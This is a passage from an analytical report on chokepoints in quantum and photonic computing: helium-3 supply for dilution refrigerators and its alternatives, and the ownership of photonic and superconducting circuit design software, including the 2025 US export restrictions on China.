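where $\dot{n}$ is the number of moles of helium-3 crossing each second. The Bluefors XLD1000sl provides about 1,000 microwatts at 100 millikelvin, which requires about 0.0012 moles a second, or 1.6 litres of gas a minute. The machine holds about 40 litres, so the whole charge goes round roughly every 25 minutes. If it vented the gas, it would use about 840,000 litres a year, some 20 times what the world produces.

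A dilution refrigerator therefore keeps its helium-3. The owner buys one charge and later replaces whatever leaks or escapes during servicing.

### Waiting for tritium to decay

Natural helium contains very little helium-3. Almost all of the supply comes from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments make for nuclear weapons and that some power reactors produce as a by-product. Half of any quantity of tritium turns into helium-3 in 12.3 years. One kilogram contains 1,000/3.016, or about 332, moles of atoms, and a mole of gas fills 22.4 litres at 0°C and atmospheric pressure. In its first year the kilogram yields

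$$332 \times \left(1 - 2^{-1/12.3}\right) \times 22.4 \approx 407\ \text{litres}$$

A kilogram of tritium would yield about 7,400 litres of helium-3 as it decays over many decades. Nobody can speed up the decay, so making more tritium increases the helium-3 supply only slowly. A programme that produced an extra kilogram of tritium every year would eventually yield 7,400 litres of helium-3 a year, but after ten years it would have reached only 43% of that rate. *The Helium-3 Shortage*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, estimated that tritium made outside the weapons budget would cost $11,000 to $18,000 for each litre of helium-3 it eventually yielded.

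| Country | Where the tritium comes from | Who sells the helium-3 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear weapons stockpile | Department of Energy (DOE) |
| Russia | Weapons-related stocks | Russian suppliers, shut out of Western markets since 2022 |
| Canada | Ontario Power Generation's heavy-water reactors | Its subsidiary Laurentis, with Air Liquide as distributor |
| South Korea | Heavy-water reactors at Wolsong | No public sales |
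| Romania | Heavy-water reactors at Cernavoda | Nobody yet; trial operation of a tritium plant is due in 2027 |

*Managing Critical Isotopes* (2011), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives American helium-3 output as 8,000 to 10,000 litres a year. Producing that much gas would take roughly 20 to 25 kilograms of decaying tritium. Officials had treated such output figures as classified because they feared that outsiders would use them to calculate the amount of tritium.

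World helium-3 production was about 40,000 litres in both 2024 and 2025, according to USGS (2026), most of it from Canada, Russia and the United States. If those three countries produced all of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by country would be at least 3,333. Ivezic relays a lower production estimate of 22,000 to 30,000 litres, with demand at 40,000 to 60,000. The production figures may differ partly because sellers can release gas that has built up over years. An estimated 100,000 litres had built up in Ontario's stored tritium by 2017, according to Ivezic's *Helium-3 Alternatives* (2026).

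The price of helium-3 depends on its purity and the buyer. Gizmodo's *Moon Helium Deal Marks the Largest Space Resource Grab Yet* cites a 2024 estimate of about $2,500 a litre, while Ivezic puts gas pure enough for a refrigerator above $10,000. Sellers sometimes quote prices by weight, which causes confusion. The chief executive of the American space company Interlune cites $20 million a kilogram, which Ivezic takes to be the price of purified gas. But a kilogram is about 7,400 litres, so this works out to about $2,700 a litre, which looks more like the ordinary bulk price.

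Governments already have the legal means to restrict helium-3. Countries generally control its export because a reactor can turn it back into tritium. The US Department of Energy also chooses whom it sells to, and it has rationed the gas before.

### The shortage of 2008

Helium-3 absorbs neutrons very well, which makes it useful for detecting smuggled nuclear material. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government installed more than 1,400 radiation detectors at its own ports and borders. At about 50 litres of helium-3 each, they would have required about 70,000 litres, and American programmes abroad needed more.

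The US government sold or transferred nearly 210,000 litres of helium-3 from 2003 to 2009, three times as fast as it produced the gas. According to the Congressional Research Service, the national stock fell from 235,000 litres in 2001 to about 50,000 in 2010.

Nobody was responsible for comparing helium-3 sales with supply. One part of the US Department of Energy extracted the gas and another sold it, and they did not discuss how much remained. The sellers estimated demand partly by logging telephone enquiries. In 2008 they recorded nine calls, for a total of 1,226 litres, but the Government Accountability Office found from the gas company Linde's records that actual demand was nearly 60,000 litres. That August, the weapons side of the department gave more than 34,000 litres to a physics laboratory and told the sellers only afterwards.

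DOE stopped auctioning helium-3 in September 2008, three months after a detector contractor reported that it could not get enough gas. An interagency committee took over allocation in July 2009. It gave first priority to uses with no substitute, including research at very low temperatures, then to detectors at foreign ports and borders, and then to projects that had already spent a lot of money. Domestic border detectors got no more helium-3, although they had accounted for much of the demand.

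Users received about 9,400 litres of helium-3 in fiscal year 2010, less than a third of average annual sales from 2003 to 2009. Low-temperature researchers took only 452 of the 1,800 litres the committee had allocated them. The price may have deterred some of them. DOE had auctioned the gas for $40 to $85 a litre and now charged $365.

Engineers replaced helium-3 in border detectors within about three years. The American Institute of Physics reported that one design using boron-10 finished field testing in July 2011. In *Neutron Detectors* (2011), GAO judged the design mature enough for the government to use with confidence, and officials expected to have it within months. The engineers had a head start because they already knew that boron-10 and lithium-6 also absorb neutrons.

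A dilution refrigerator needs helium-3, a fermion that stays liquid near absolute zero and keeps dissolving in helium-4. No other stable substance does this, so quantum computing companies cannot use another gas in its place in the same machine. They can instead replace the whole cooling method or choose qubits that work at higher temperatures.

DOE now plans to increase its helium-3 inventory, according to its Office of Science, so it might notice the next shortage sooner. But in a recent review, GAO again recommended that the department find a systematic way to assess demand for the isotopes it sells.

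### Buying helium-3 from the Moon

Interlune wants to collect helium-3 that the solar wind has deposited in lunar soil over billions of years. In September 2025 Bluefors, the Finnish company that leads the market for dilution refrigerators, agreed to buy up to 10,000 litres a year from Interlune for delivery from 2028 to 2037 (Bluefors, 2025). At 40 litres each, the maximum would fill 250 refrigerators a year, or 2,500 in all. By the time of the agreement, Bluefors had delivered just over 1,500.

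CIM Magazine's *Mining the moon's helium* values the deal at more than $300 million. If Bluefors buys the full 100,000 litres, that is about $3,000 a litre, close to the bulk price on Earth.

Maybell Quantum, an American refrigerator maker, signed a similar agreement with Interlune in May 2025. Interlune is to supply "thousands of liters" in yearly deliveries from 2029 to 2035, according to the press release in The Quantum Insider, *Maybell Quantum Secures Helium-3 Supply from Interlune for Scalable Cryogenics*. Space Insider's *Interlune Announces Two Buyers of Moon-Mined Helium-3* reports this as thousands every year, but the wording could also mean the total. For example, 2,000 litres would be enough for 50 refrigerators, either over the whole contract or each year. DOE also agreed to buy lunar helium-3 from Interlune, but only three litres, less than a tenth of what one refrigerator needs.

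Interlune has not yet extracted any helium-3 on the Moon. Ivezic reports that the company plans a demonstration in 2027 and a pilot plant by 2029. Its deliveries to Bluefors are due to begin in 2028, so the first helium-3 it delivers will probably have to come from Earth if it arrives on time.

The company is also developing a way to separate helium-3 from ordinary helium. Below about 2.2 kelvin, helium-4 becomes a superfluid and flows through pores that block helium-3. Interlune (2025) expects this method to double American supply, which it puts at about 1 kilogram a year, or 7,400 litres. That looks ambitious. Helium from natural gas contains perhaps 0.2 parts per million of helium-3. If Interlune recovered half of it, the company would have to process

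$$\frac{7{,}400\ \text{litres}}{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 74\ \text{million cubic metres}$$

of helium a year, over nine-tenths of American production. Perfect recovery would halve the amount. Interlune would need unusually rich gas or access to several of the country's largest helium plants. The owners of those plants could sell the helium-4 afterwards as usual, so the method could still make sense on a smaller scale. In other countries, the supply of helium to process could be less reliable, as the Qatar shutdown showed.

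### Testing the demand forecasts

Most of the demand for helium-3 in refrigerators comes from new machines. Suppose the world has 3,000 dilution refrigerators, adds 250 a year and loses 5% of the gas in the existing ones each year, which is probably too pessimistic. If each holds 40 litres, annual demand is

$$40 \times (250 + 0.05 \times 3{,}000) = 16{,}000\ \text{litres}$$

That is 40% of the world production that USGS reports. Demand from other users and the loss of Russian supply could make the gas hard to get, but this amount is far below the largest forecasts.

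Promoters of lunar mining have claimed that quantum computing will need 300 to 400 kilograms of helium-3 a year. Four hundred kilograms is about 3 million litres, enough to fill 74,000 refrigerators a year. Ivezic thinks the promoters wrongly treat helium-3 as a fuel, as in a fusion reactor. That is probably the best explanation, although the press release about Maybell's deal says future machines could each need hundreds or thousands of litres. At 1,000 litres each, 400 kilograms would still fill 3,000 machines a year, which is hard to believe.

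Helium-3 could still run seriously short even though refrigerators recirculate it. Maybell's chief executive, Corban Tillemann-Dick, expects the number of quantum computers to grow from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Filling 10,000 ordinary refrigerators would take 400,000 litres of helium-3, or ten years of world production. Building them within a decade would use all the helium-3 produced in that time, leaving none of it to replace leaks or supply neutron detectors.

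A government that stopped helium-3 exports could therefore delay new machines without shutting down existing ones. It could not easily stop small purchases, because the 40 litres of helium-3 in one refrigerator weigh about 5 grams and would fit in a one-litre cylinder at 40 times atmospheric pressure. Inspectors would be much more likely to spot the refrigerator than the gas.

### The refrigerator makers and China

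Interlune's chief executive says that most of the quantum industry relies on Bluefors. He was announcing a large sale to the company, but Bluefors's installed base makes the claim plausible. If Bluefors has more than half the market, its share alone adds more than 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Its competitors include Maybell in the United States and older manufacturers in Britain and the Netherlands.

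Finland and the United States share control over Bluefors' machines, and the United States could also withhold the helium-3 they use. Withholding it would mostly hurt American quantum companies, which are among Bluefors' customers.

| Machine | Cooling at 100 mK | Cooling at 20 mK | Needs helium-3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefors KIDE | Over 3,000 microwatts | | Yes |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | Over 1,000 microwatts | Over 30 microwatts | Yes |
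| EZ-Q Fridge, China | 500 microwatts, reported | | Yes |
| kiutra X-Type, Germany, announced for 2027 | | 20 microwatts, specified | No |

QuantumCTek, a quantum-technology company in Hefei, makes the EZ-Q Fridge. Press reports give its cooling power as 500 microwatts at 100 millikelvin, half that of the XLD1000sl and a little below the 600-microwatt threshold in the American rule of 2024. If the figure is right, China can make a refrigerator about as powerful as those that companies can still export from the United States without a licence under that rule. A laboratory could use such machines for research and for modest processors. Larger processors would need several machines or a more powerful one, because each extra qubit usually adds wires that carry in heat.

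China would still need helium-3 to fill its dilution refrigerators. It has nuclear weapons and, according to the Congressional Research Service, heavy-water reactors, so it has its own tritium. The amount of helium-3 it recovers is not public. A hundred refrigerators at 40 litres each would need 4,000 litres, about a year's output from 10 kilograms of tritium. Russia could also supply the gas, since Western buyers no longer take it. A Western ban on helium-3 exports would therefore probably raise China's costs and slow its largest projects without ending its research.

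### Cooling with magnets

Magnetic cooling reaches similar temperatures without helium-3. A magnetic refrigerator applies a strong field to a material whose atoms behave like tiny magnets. The atoms line up and the material gives off heat, which a warmer stage carries away. The refrigerator then isolates the material from that stage and slowly reduces the field. As the atoms fall out of alignment, the material absorbs heat from whatever it touches.

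A magnetic refrigerator that uses a single piece of cooling material has to stop and recharge once the magnetic field has been reduced to zero. A refrigerator that alternates between several pieces can cool continuously. In early 2026 the German company kiutra published results from a demonstrator that stayed below 30 millikelvin and had enough wiring for a five-qubit processor.

Its cooling power was just over 3 microwatts at 50 millikelvin, while the formula for dilution cooling suggests the XLD1000sl could ideally provide about 250 microwatts at that temperature. The X-Type would close much of the gap if it met its specification of 20 microwatts at 20 millikelvin. Ivezic is right to wait for measurements from customers, who will attach hundreds of wires to the X-Type. It must also keep its strong magnets from disturbing the qubits.

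China is working on magnetic cooling too. Tom's Hardware's *China develops new ultra-cold alloy* describes a Chinese compound of europium, cobalt and aluminium that conducts heat unusually well for this kind of material, so it can cool other parts more effectively. Europium is a rare earth, as is the ytterbium in another promising refrigerant, so switching to magnetic cooling could replace a dependence on tritium owners with a dependence on China. A stockpile would help, as it would for the rare earths in pulse-tube coolers.

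*As helium-3 runs scarce, researchers seek new ways to chill quantum computers* (Savitsky, 2026) also describes electronic coolers built into the chip and suggests that future machines may combine several methods. In 2025 researchers in Sweden and the United States used a tiny superconducting circuit to cool one qubit to an effective temperature of 22 millikelvin. The circuit does not cool the surrounding wiring, so it cannot replace a refrigerator, but it might eventually let the refrigerator run warmer.

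### Qubits that work above 1 kelvin

Some silicon spin qubits already work at temperatures that helium-4 can reach. Bluefors sells a machine without helium-3 that removes 200 to 700 milliwatts of heat at 1 to 1.2 kelvin, hundreds of times the XLD1000sl's cooling power at 100 millikelvin. With that much cooling, engineers could put more control electronics next to the qubits.

The warmer qubits have higher error rates. In 2024 a team at the Australian company Diraq reported that two-qubit operations above 1 kelvin succeeded 98.92% of the time. Ivezic considers at least 99.5% necessary for practical error correction, so Diraq's error rate of 1.08% is about twice the limit. A higher error rate means using more physical qubits to protect each piece of information. Diraq has since passed 99% with chips from a commercial foundry, but only at millikelvin temperatures.

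If silicon qubits reach 99.5% fidelity above 1 kelvin, their makers could stop buying helium-3. Google and IBM could not simply run their superconducting processors at 1 kelvin, because heat would put a 5-gigahertz qubit in its excited state about 44% of the time.

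## Design software for photonic and superconducting circuits

Chip designers need software to predict how a circuit will behave and to draw it in a form a foundry can manufacture. American companies own most of the commercial programs for photonic chips. In May 2025, the US government cut China off from the largest chip-design software companies within days, and it lifted the restriction about six weeks later. Even a long cut-off would probably not stop teams from designing photonic or superconducting circuits, because they have free alternatives, but it could seriously harm a company that also has to design the advanced electronic chips that control those circuits.

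### Designing one photonic circuit

A two-armed modulator like those on lithium niobate chips can also be made of silicon, with a splitter at each end and a heater on one arm.

The designer first simulates each component. The usual method divides the space around a component, such as a splitter, into tiny cubes and repeatedly calculates the electric and magnetic fields in every cube, advancing a fraction of a femtosecond each time. With cubes 20 nanometres wide, a region of 10 by 4 by 2 micrometres contains 10 million of them, which a modern GPU can handle in minutes. Halving the cubes' width gives eight times as many cubes, and the time steps must be half as long, so the simulation requires 16 times as much computation.

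Nobody can simulate a whole photonic processor this way. One of Lightmatter's cores covers about 350 square millimetres, and storing the fields in a layer 2 micrometres thick at the same resolution would take about 2,000 terabytes of memory. Designers therefore reduce each component to a table of the amount and phase of the light leaving each port at each wavelength.

A circuit simulator combines these tables. It can show, for example, how much an imperfect splitter matters. If both splitters send a fraction $\kappa$ of the light across to the other waveguide, one of the circuit's two outputs can never get darker than

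$$(1 - 2\kappa)^2$$

of the incoming light. A perfect splitter has $\kappa = 0.5$, so nothing leaks. At 0.55 the leak is 1%, about two and a half steps on the 256-level scale that an 8-bit number needs. At 0.52 it is less than half a step.

Layout software then turns the circuit into shapes for the foundry's masks. Waveguides have to bend gently enough to keep the light in. Most photonic chips have only one or two waveguide layers, so the software can't route waveguides over one another as freely as metal wires. It also has to control their length, because a difference of a fraction of a micrometre between the two arms of an interferometer changes the relative phase of the light.

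The last step is to check the layout against the foundry's process design kit (PDK), which gives the narrowest shapes and gaps the process can make. A second check confirms that the layout connects the components as the designer intended. Most checking programs were originally written for electronic chips, whose shapes are mainly rectangles, so smooth curves can trigger false errors.

A process design kit (PDK) usually includes splitters, modulators and detectors that the foundry has built and measured. A designer who uses only these can skip simulating individual components.

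### How the superconducting flow differs

Ordinary circuit simulators often have no model of a Josephson junction. A designer of single flux quantum (SFQ) circuits needs one that solves

$$I = I_c \sin\varphi + \frac{V}{R} + C\frac{dV}{dt}, \qquad V = \frac{\Phi_0}{2\pi}\frac{d\varphi}{dt}$$

Here $I$ is the current through the junction, $I_c$ its critical current, $V$ the voltage, $R$ the resistance and $C$ the capacitance. $\varphi$ is the phase difference between the quantum waves in the two superconductors, and $\Phi_0$ is the flux quantum, $h/2e$. Each time $\varphi$ advances by a full turn, the junction emits one pulse.

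The designer also has to work out the inductance of almost every wire. A loop can store a pulse if its inductance multiplied by the junction's critical current is roughly $\Phi_0$ or more. For a 50-microampere junction, that means about 41 picohenries, while a 5-picohenry wire passes the pulse along. The inductance depends on the wire's shape, the metal around it and how far magnetic fields reach into the niobium. An extraction program calculates the inductance from the layout, and the designer redraws the wire until the value is right.

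Timing is harder in SFQ circuits than in ordinary chips because most SFQ gates need their own clock pulse. Pulses travel along a superconducting wire at roughly a third of the speed of light, or 100 micrometres per picosecond. One millimetre of wire therefore delays a pulse by 10 picoseconds, a fifth of the clock period at 20 gigahertz. Layout software has to balance the delays between routes, often by adding gates that only delay a signal.

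### Who owns the tools

| Step | Main commercial tools | Free tools |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic components | Lumerical (Synopsys, US); RSoft (Keysight, US); Tidy3D (Flexcompute, US) | Meep |
| Photonic circuits | Lumerical Interconnect and OptSim (Synopsys, US); VPIphotonics (Germany); PICWave (Photon Design, UK) | SAX |
| Photonic layout | IPKISS (Luceda, Belgium); Virtuoso (Cadence, US); OptoCompiler (Synopsys, US); L-Edit (Siemens, Germany) | GDSFactory, KLayout |
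| Rule checks | Calibre (Siemens, Germany) | KLayout |
| Superconducting circuits | Synopsys (US) | JoSIM (South Africa), WRspice (US) |
| Inductance extraction | InductEx (SUN Magnetics, South Africa) | FastHenry |

The best market data come from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviewed Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, then the owner of Lumerical. According to the CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys, Inc. of ANSYS, Inc* (2025), Lumerical and RSoft together had 60–70% of the market for photonic component simulation in 2023.

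In photonic circuit simulation, Lumerical Interconnect had 40–50% of the market, VPIphotonics 30–40%, OptSim 10–20% and Photon Design 5–10%. In photonic layout, Luceda had 30–40%, which the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought was probably too high, while Synopsys and Cadence had 20–30% each and Siemens had 5–10%. Using the midpoint of each range, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is roughly 3,500 for circuit simulation and 2,500 for layout, both above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

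These are shares of revenue, so free programs count as zero however many people use them. A government that used these figures to judge its power would overestimate it.

### The merger and China's conditions

Synopsys, which owned RSoft, agreed in January 2024 to buy Ansys, which owned Lumerical, for about $35 billion. Without action by regulators, the deal would have given both products the same owner. *In the Matter of Synopsys, Inc. and ANSYS, Inc.*, a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission, describes the two companies as each other's closest competitor in photonic software, with nearly a dozen smaller suppliers sharing the rest of the market.

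The FTC required Synopsys to sell its optical and photonic software to Keysight, an American maker of test equipment. The merger closed on 17 July 2025. By October, Synopsys had all the approvals it needed for the sale and expected to complete it within a week (Synopsys, 2025). The CMA had found no competition problem in circuit simulation or layout, so Synopsys probably kept OptSim and OptoCompiler.

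The sale preserved competition but did not reduce American control, since American companies still own both Lumerical and RSoft. Lumerical began in Vancouver, so some of the know-how is probably in Canada.

The merger also needed approval from China's competition regulator, which granted it on 14 July with eight conditions (Caixin Global, 2025). The regulator required the same sale of Synopsys's optical and photonic-device business and imposed rules on the merged company's conduct for ten years (MLex, *Synopsys-Ansys merger approved by China's SAMR with conditions*, 2025). Synopsys must honour existing contracts and keep supporting standard file formats, and it cannot force customers to buy products together (Hu, Kang and colleagues, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). It also cannot refuse Chinese customers who want to renew their contracts (Bloomberg Tax, *Synopsys Set to Close $35 Billion Ansys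 Deal After China’s Nod*, 2025).

If Washington restricted Synopsys's sales again, the company would have to follow American law, and China could then accuse it of breaking the renewal condition. Schnitger Corp's *China finally grants approval for Synopsys+Ansys* (2025) suggests that the related promise to supply customers on fair terms may apply only as far as American and Chinese law allow. Nvidia's experience suggests that such an accusation is a real risk. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox with conditions in 2020, and announced in September 2025 that a preliminary investigation had found a violation.

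### Forty days of restrictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security notified Cadence and Siemens of the new restrictions on 23 May 2025, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. Cadence needed a licence to supply chip-design software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user elsewhere (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The bureau cited an unacceptable risk of military use (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

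These categories cover fairly ordinary electronics software, which companies could normally sell to civilian Chinese customers without a licence. Such letters bind only the companies that receive them, so the bureau can impose a restriction without publishing a rule and withdraw it just as quickly.

The companies complied within days. By 29 May, Chinese customers could not download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, though Synopsys's software was still available, according to Caixin Global (2025). Synopsys then stopped taking new orders in China, according to a Reuters report relayed in Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). Siemens is German, but its software business is based in Texas, and Hemmelgarn (2025) confirmed in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that it had restricted Chinese customers' access.

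Losing downloads is not the same as losing the software. Chip-design programs usually run on the customer's own computers, under a licence that lasts a few years. If every licence lasts three years and expiry dates are spread evenly, the share that runs out in 40 days is

$$\frac{40}{3 \times 365} \approx 3.7\%$$

After a full year it would be a third. Most Chinese users therefore could not get updates or support or make new purchases, and the restriction probably ended too soon to delay many chips.

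The software restrictions ended as part of a trade deal. American and Chinese officials met in London in early June, and on 27 June China's commerce ministry described a framework under which China would review applications for controlled exports and the United States would cancel some restrictions, according to Caixin Global (2025). On 2 July, Synopsys received a letter withdrawing the restrictions (Synopsys, 2025). Hemmelgarn (2025) announced the next day that Siemens had resumed sales.

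The consultancy Trivium China (2025) thought the ban looked like a negotiating tactic, because keeping it would have been disproportionately disruptive. The timing supports this view, since any risk of military use was the same in July as in May.

The restriction also had costs for the United States. Synopsys earned nearly $1 billion in China in its 2024 financial year, about 16% of its sales, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. At that rate, 34 days of sales in China are worth about $93 million, although customers may have placed many of those orders later. Chinese competitors' shares rose on the news. Synopsys, Siemens and Cadence have more than 70% of China's chip design software market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025), so Chinese rivals have a lot to gain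 if customers decide American suppliers are unreliable.

### Were photonic tools included?

Photonic tools do not appear in public accounts of the letters. Lumerical, the most widely used simulator, still belonged to Ansys, which was not one of the three companies publicly known to have received a letter. Chinese photonics teams could therefore probably keep buying it.

Designers in China would have had more trouble with layout and rule checks. Virtuoso and Calibre are the same programs used to design electronic chips, so the restrictions almost certainly covered them. RSoft's status is less clear, because it also simulates products such as optical fibres, and Synopsys may have classified it separately. But if Synopsys really stopped all new orders in China, RSoft's classification made no difference in practice.

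A similar letter today could affect photonics more, because Synopsys now owns Lumerical.

### What a longer cut-off would do

The US government would have some advantages in a longer dispute. Licences expire, and old versions of a program gradually stop working well with new design kits. Cloud programs such as Tidy3D, which does its calculations on Flexcompute's servers, could stop immediately. Customers gave the CMA no evidence of credible alternatives to Lumerical and RSoft for simulating components.

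But the CMA was asking whether other suppliers would keep a merged company from raising prices, and customers may reject a program because it is slower or less convenient. A team that has lost access to Lumerical only needs a program that gives correct results. Meep solves the same equations, and its source code is already on computers around the world. The team might lose months, but not years, adapting its models and learning the new program.

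Customers already mix tools from different suppliers. The CMA learned that one used OptSim with Cadence's Virtuoso and another used it with Luceda's IPKISS, although Synopsys had never built a connection to either. When it asked customers what they would do if Lumerical Interconnect stopped working with their layout program, about half said they would change the layout program and the other half the simulator. European companies sell both kinds of program, so the United States would need Belgium, Germany and Britain to join a ban.

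Cracked copies of commercial engineering software also circulate online. Companies that sell products abroad have good reasons to avoid them, including the risk of lawsuits, but those reasons may not deter a military laboratory.

Photonic designs also need less automation than electronic ones. Lightmatter's four cores contain 65,536 multipliers, but these are largely copies of one design, and a short GDSFactory script can place them in a grid. The engineers' main difficulty is designing the first multiplier correctly.

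Designers of superconducting circuits depend even less on commercial software. JoSIM and WRspice are free. Stellenbosch University developed JoSIM partly with US intelligence research funding, but the US government cannot withdraw code that anyone may copy. InductEx, the most specialised commercial tool, comes from South Africa, and FastHenry can do some of the same work. Better automation will matter more if designers start using the densities that Lincoln Laboratory's fabrication already allows, and commercial companies might then gain an advantage that free tools could not easily match.

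A photonic computer's electronics are much more vulnerable to a loss of design software than its photonics. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors, and nobody could lay out and check chips of that size with a short script. Electronic design tools are also harder to replace. One customer told the CMA that switching from RedHawk, an Ansys program that checks a chip's power supply, could take five years or more of engineering work. A Chinese photonics company that lost all its American software could therefore probably finish the photonic chip long before the control chip.

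### The foundry's design kit

A foundry can withhold its process design kit (PDK), which would usually hurt a photonics team more than losing a design program. The team would have to redesign its chip for another foundry, which could take about 16 months by the earlier estimate.

Foundries are also taking over some of the simulation companies' work. Many designers now use a general electrical simulator, such as Cadence's Spectre, with models of photonic parts written in Verilog-A, a standard language. Designers can get these models from foundries. According to Synopsys and Ansys, TSMC and GlobalFoundries support this method, and most foundries that answered the CMA considered the method an alternative to dedicated photonic simulators. The foundries' models are valuable because they can be based on measurements of real chips, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

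Foundries also influence the choice of software. They test and approve certain programs for use with their processes but cannot test them all. Customers told the CMA that this approval was important. A Chinese team that switched to a free tool could find that its foundry's design kit does not support it.

A government can also learn more from the distribution of PDKs than from software licences. To receive the kit, a designer normally has to identify itself and sign a confidentiality agreement months before any chip exists. A software company knows who bought a licence but usually cannot see what the customer designs with it.

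A process design kit (PDK) is a set of files that could be leaked. A team with a leaked kit could design a chip but could not get it made without the foundry, so the foundry's power comes from its factory. Withholding the kit lets a foundry refuse a customer early, but this works only if other foundries also refuse. Chinese foundries can write their own kits, and some Western research groups, including the University of Southampton's Cornerstone project, publish theirs.

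Foundries can act on new rules quickly. After the US tightened its foundry rule in November 2026, TSMC paused several shipments while it checked its customers, according to Nikkei Asia, cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. The delays reportedly affected chips for phones and cars as well as data centres. The rule does not cover photonic chips made with older processes, and a similar rule for photonic design kits would need Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and several European countries to cooperate.

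For superconducting chips, the US government could deny foreign teams the process design kit (PDK) for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's fabrication line, but researchers at Stellenbosch University have published a library of logic gates designed for Lincoln's process. A Chinese team could study those gates, but it would have to redraw them for the line in Shanghai, which uses different junctions.
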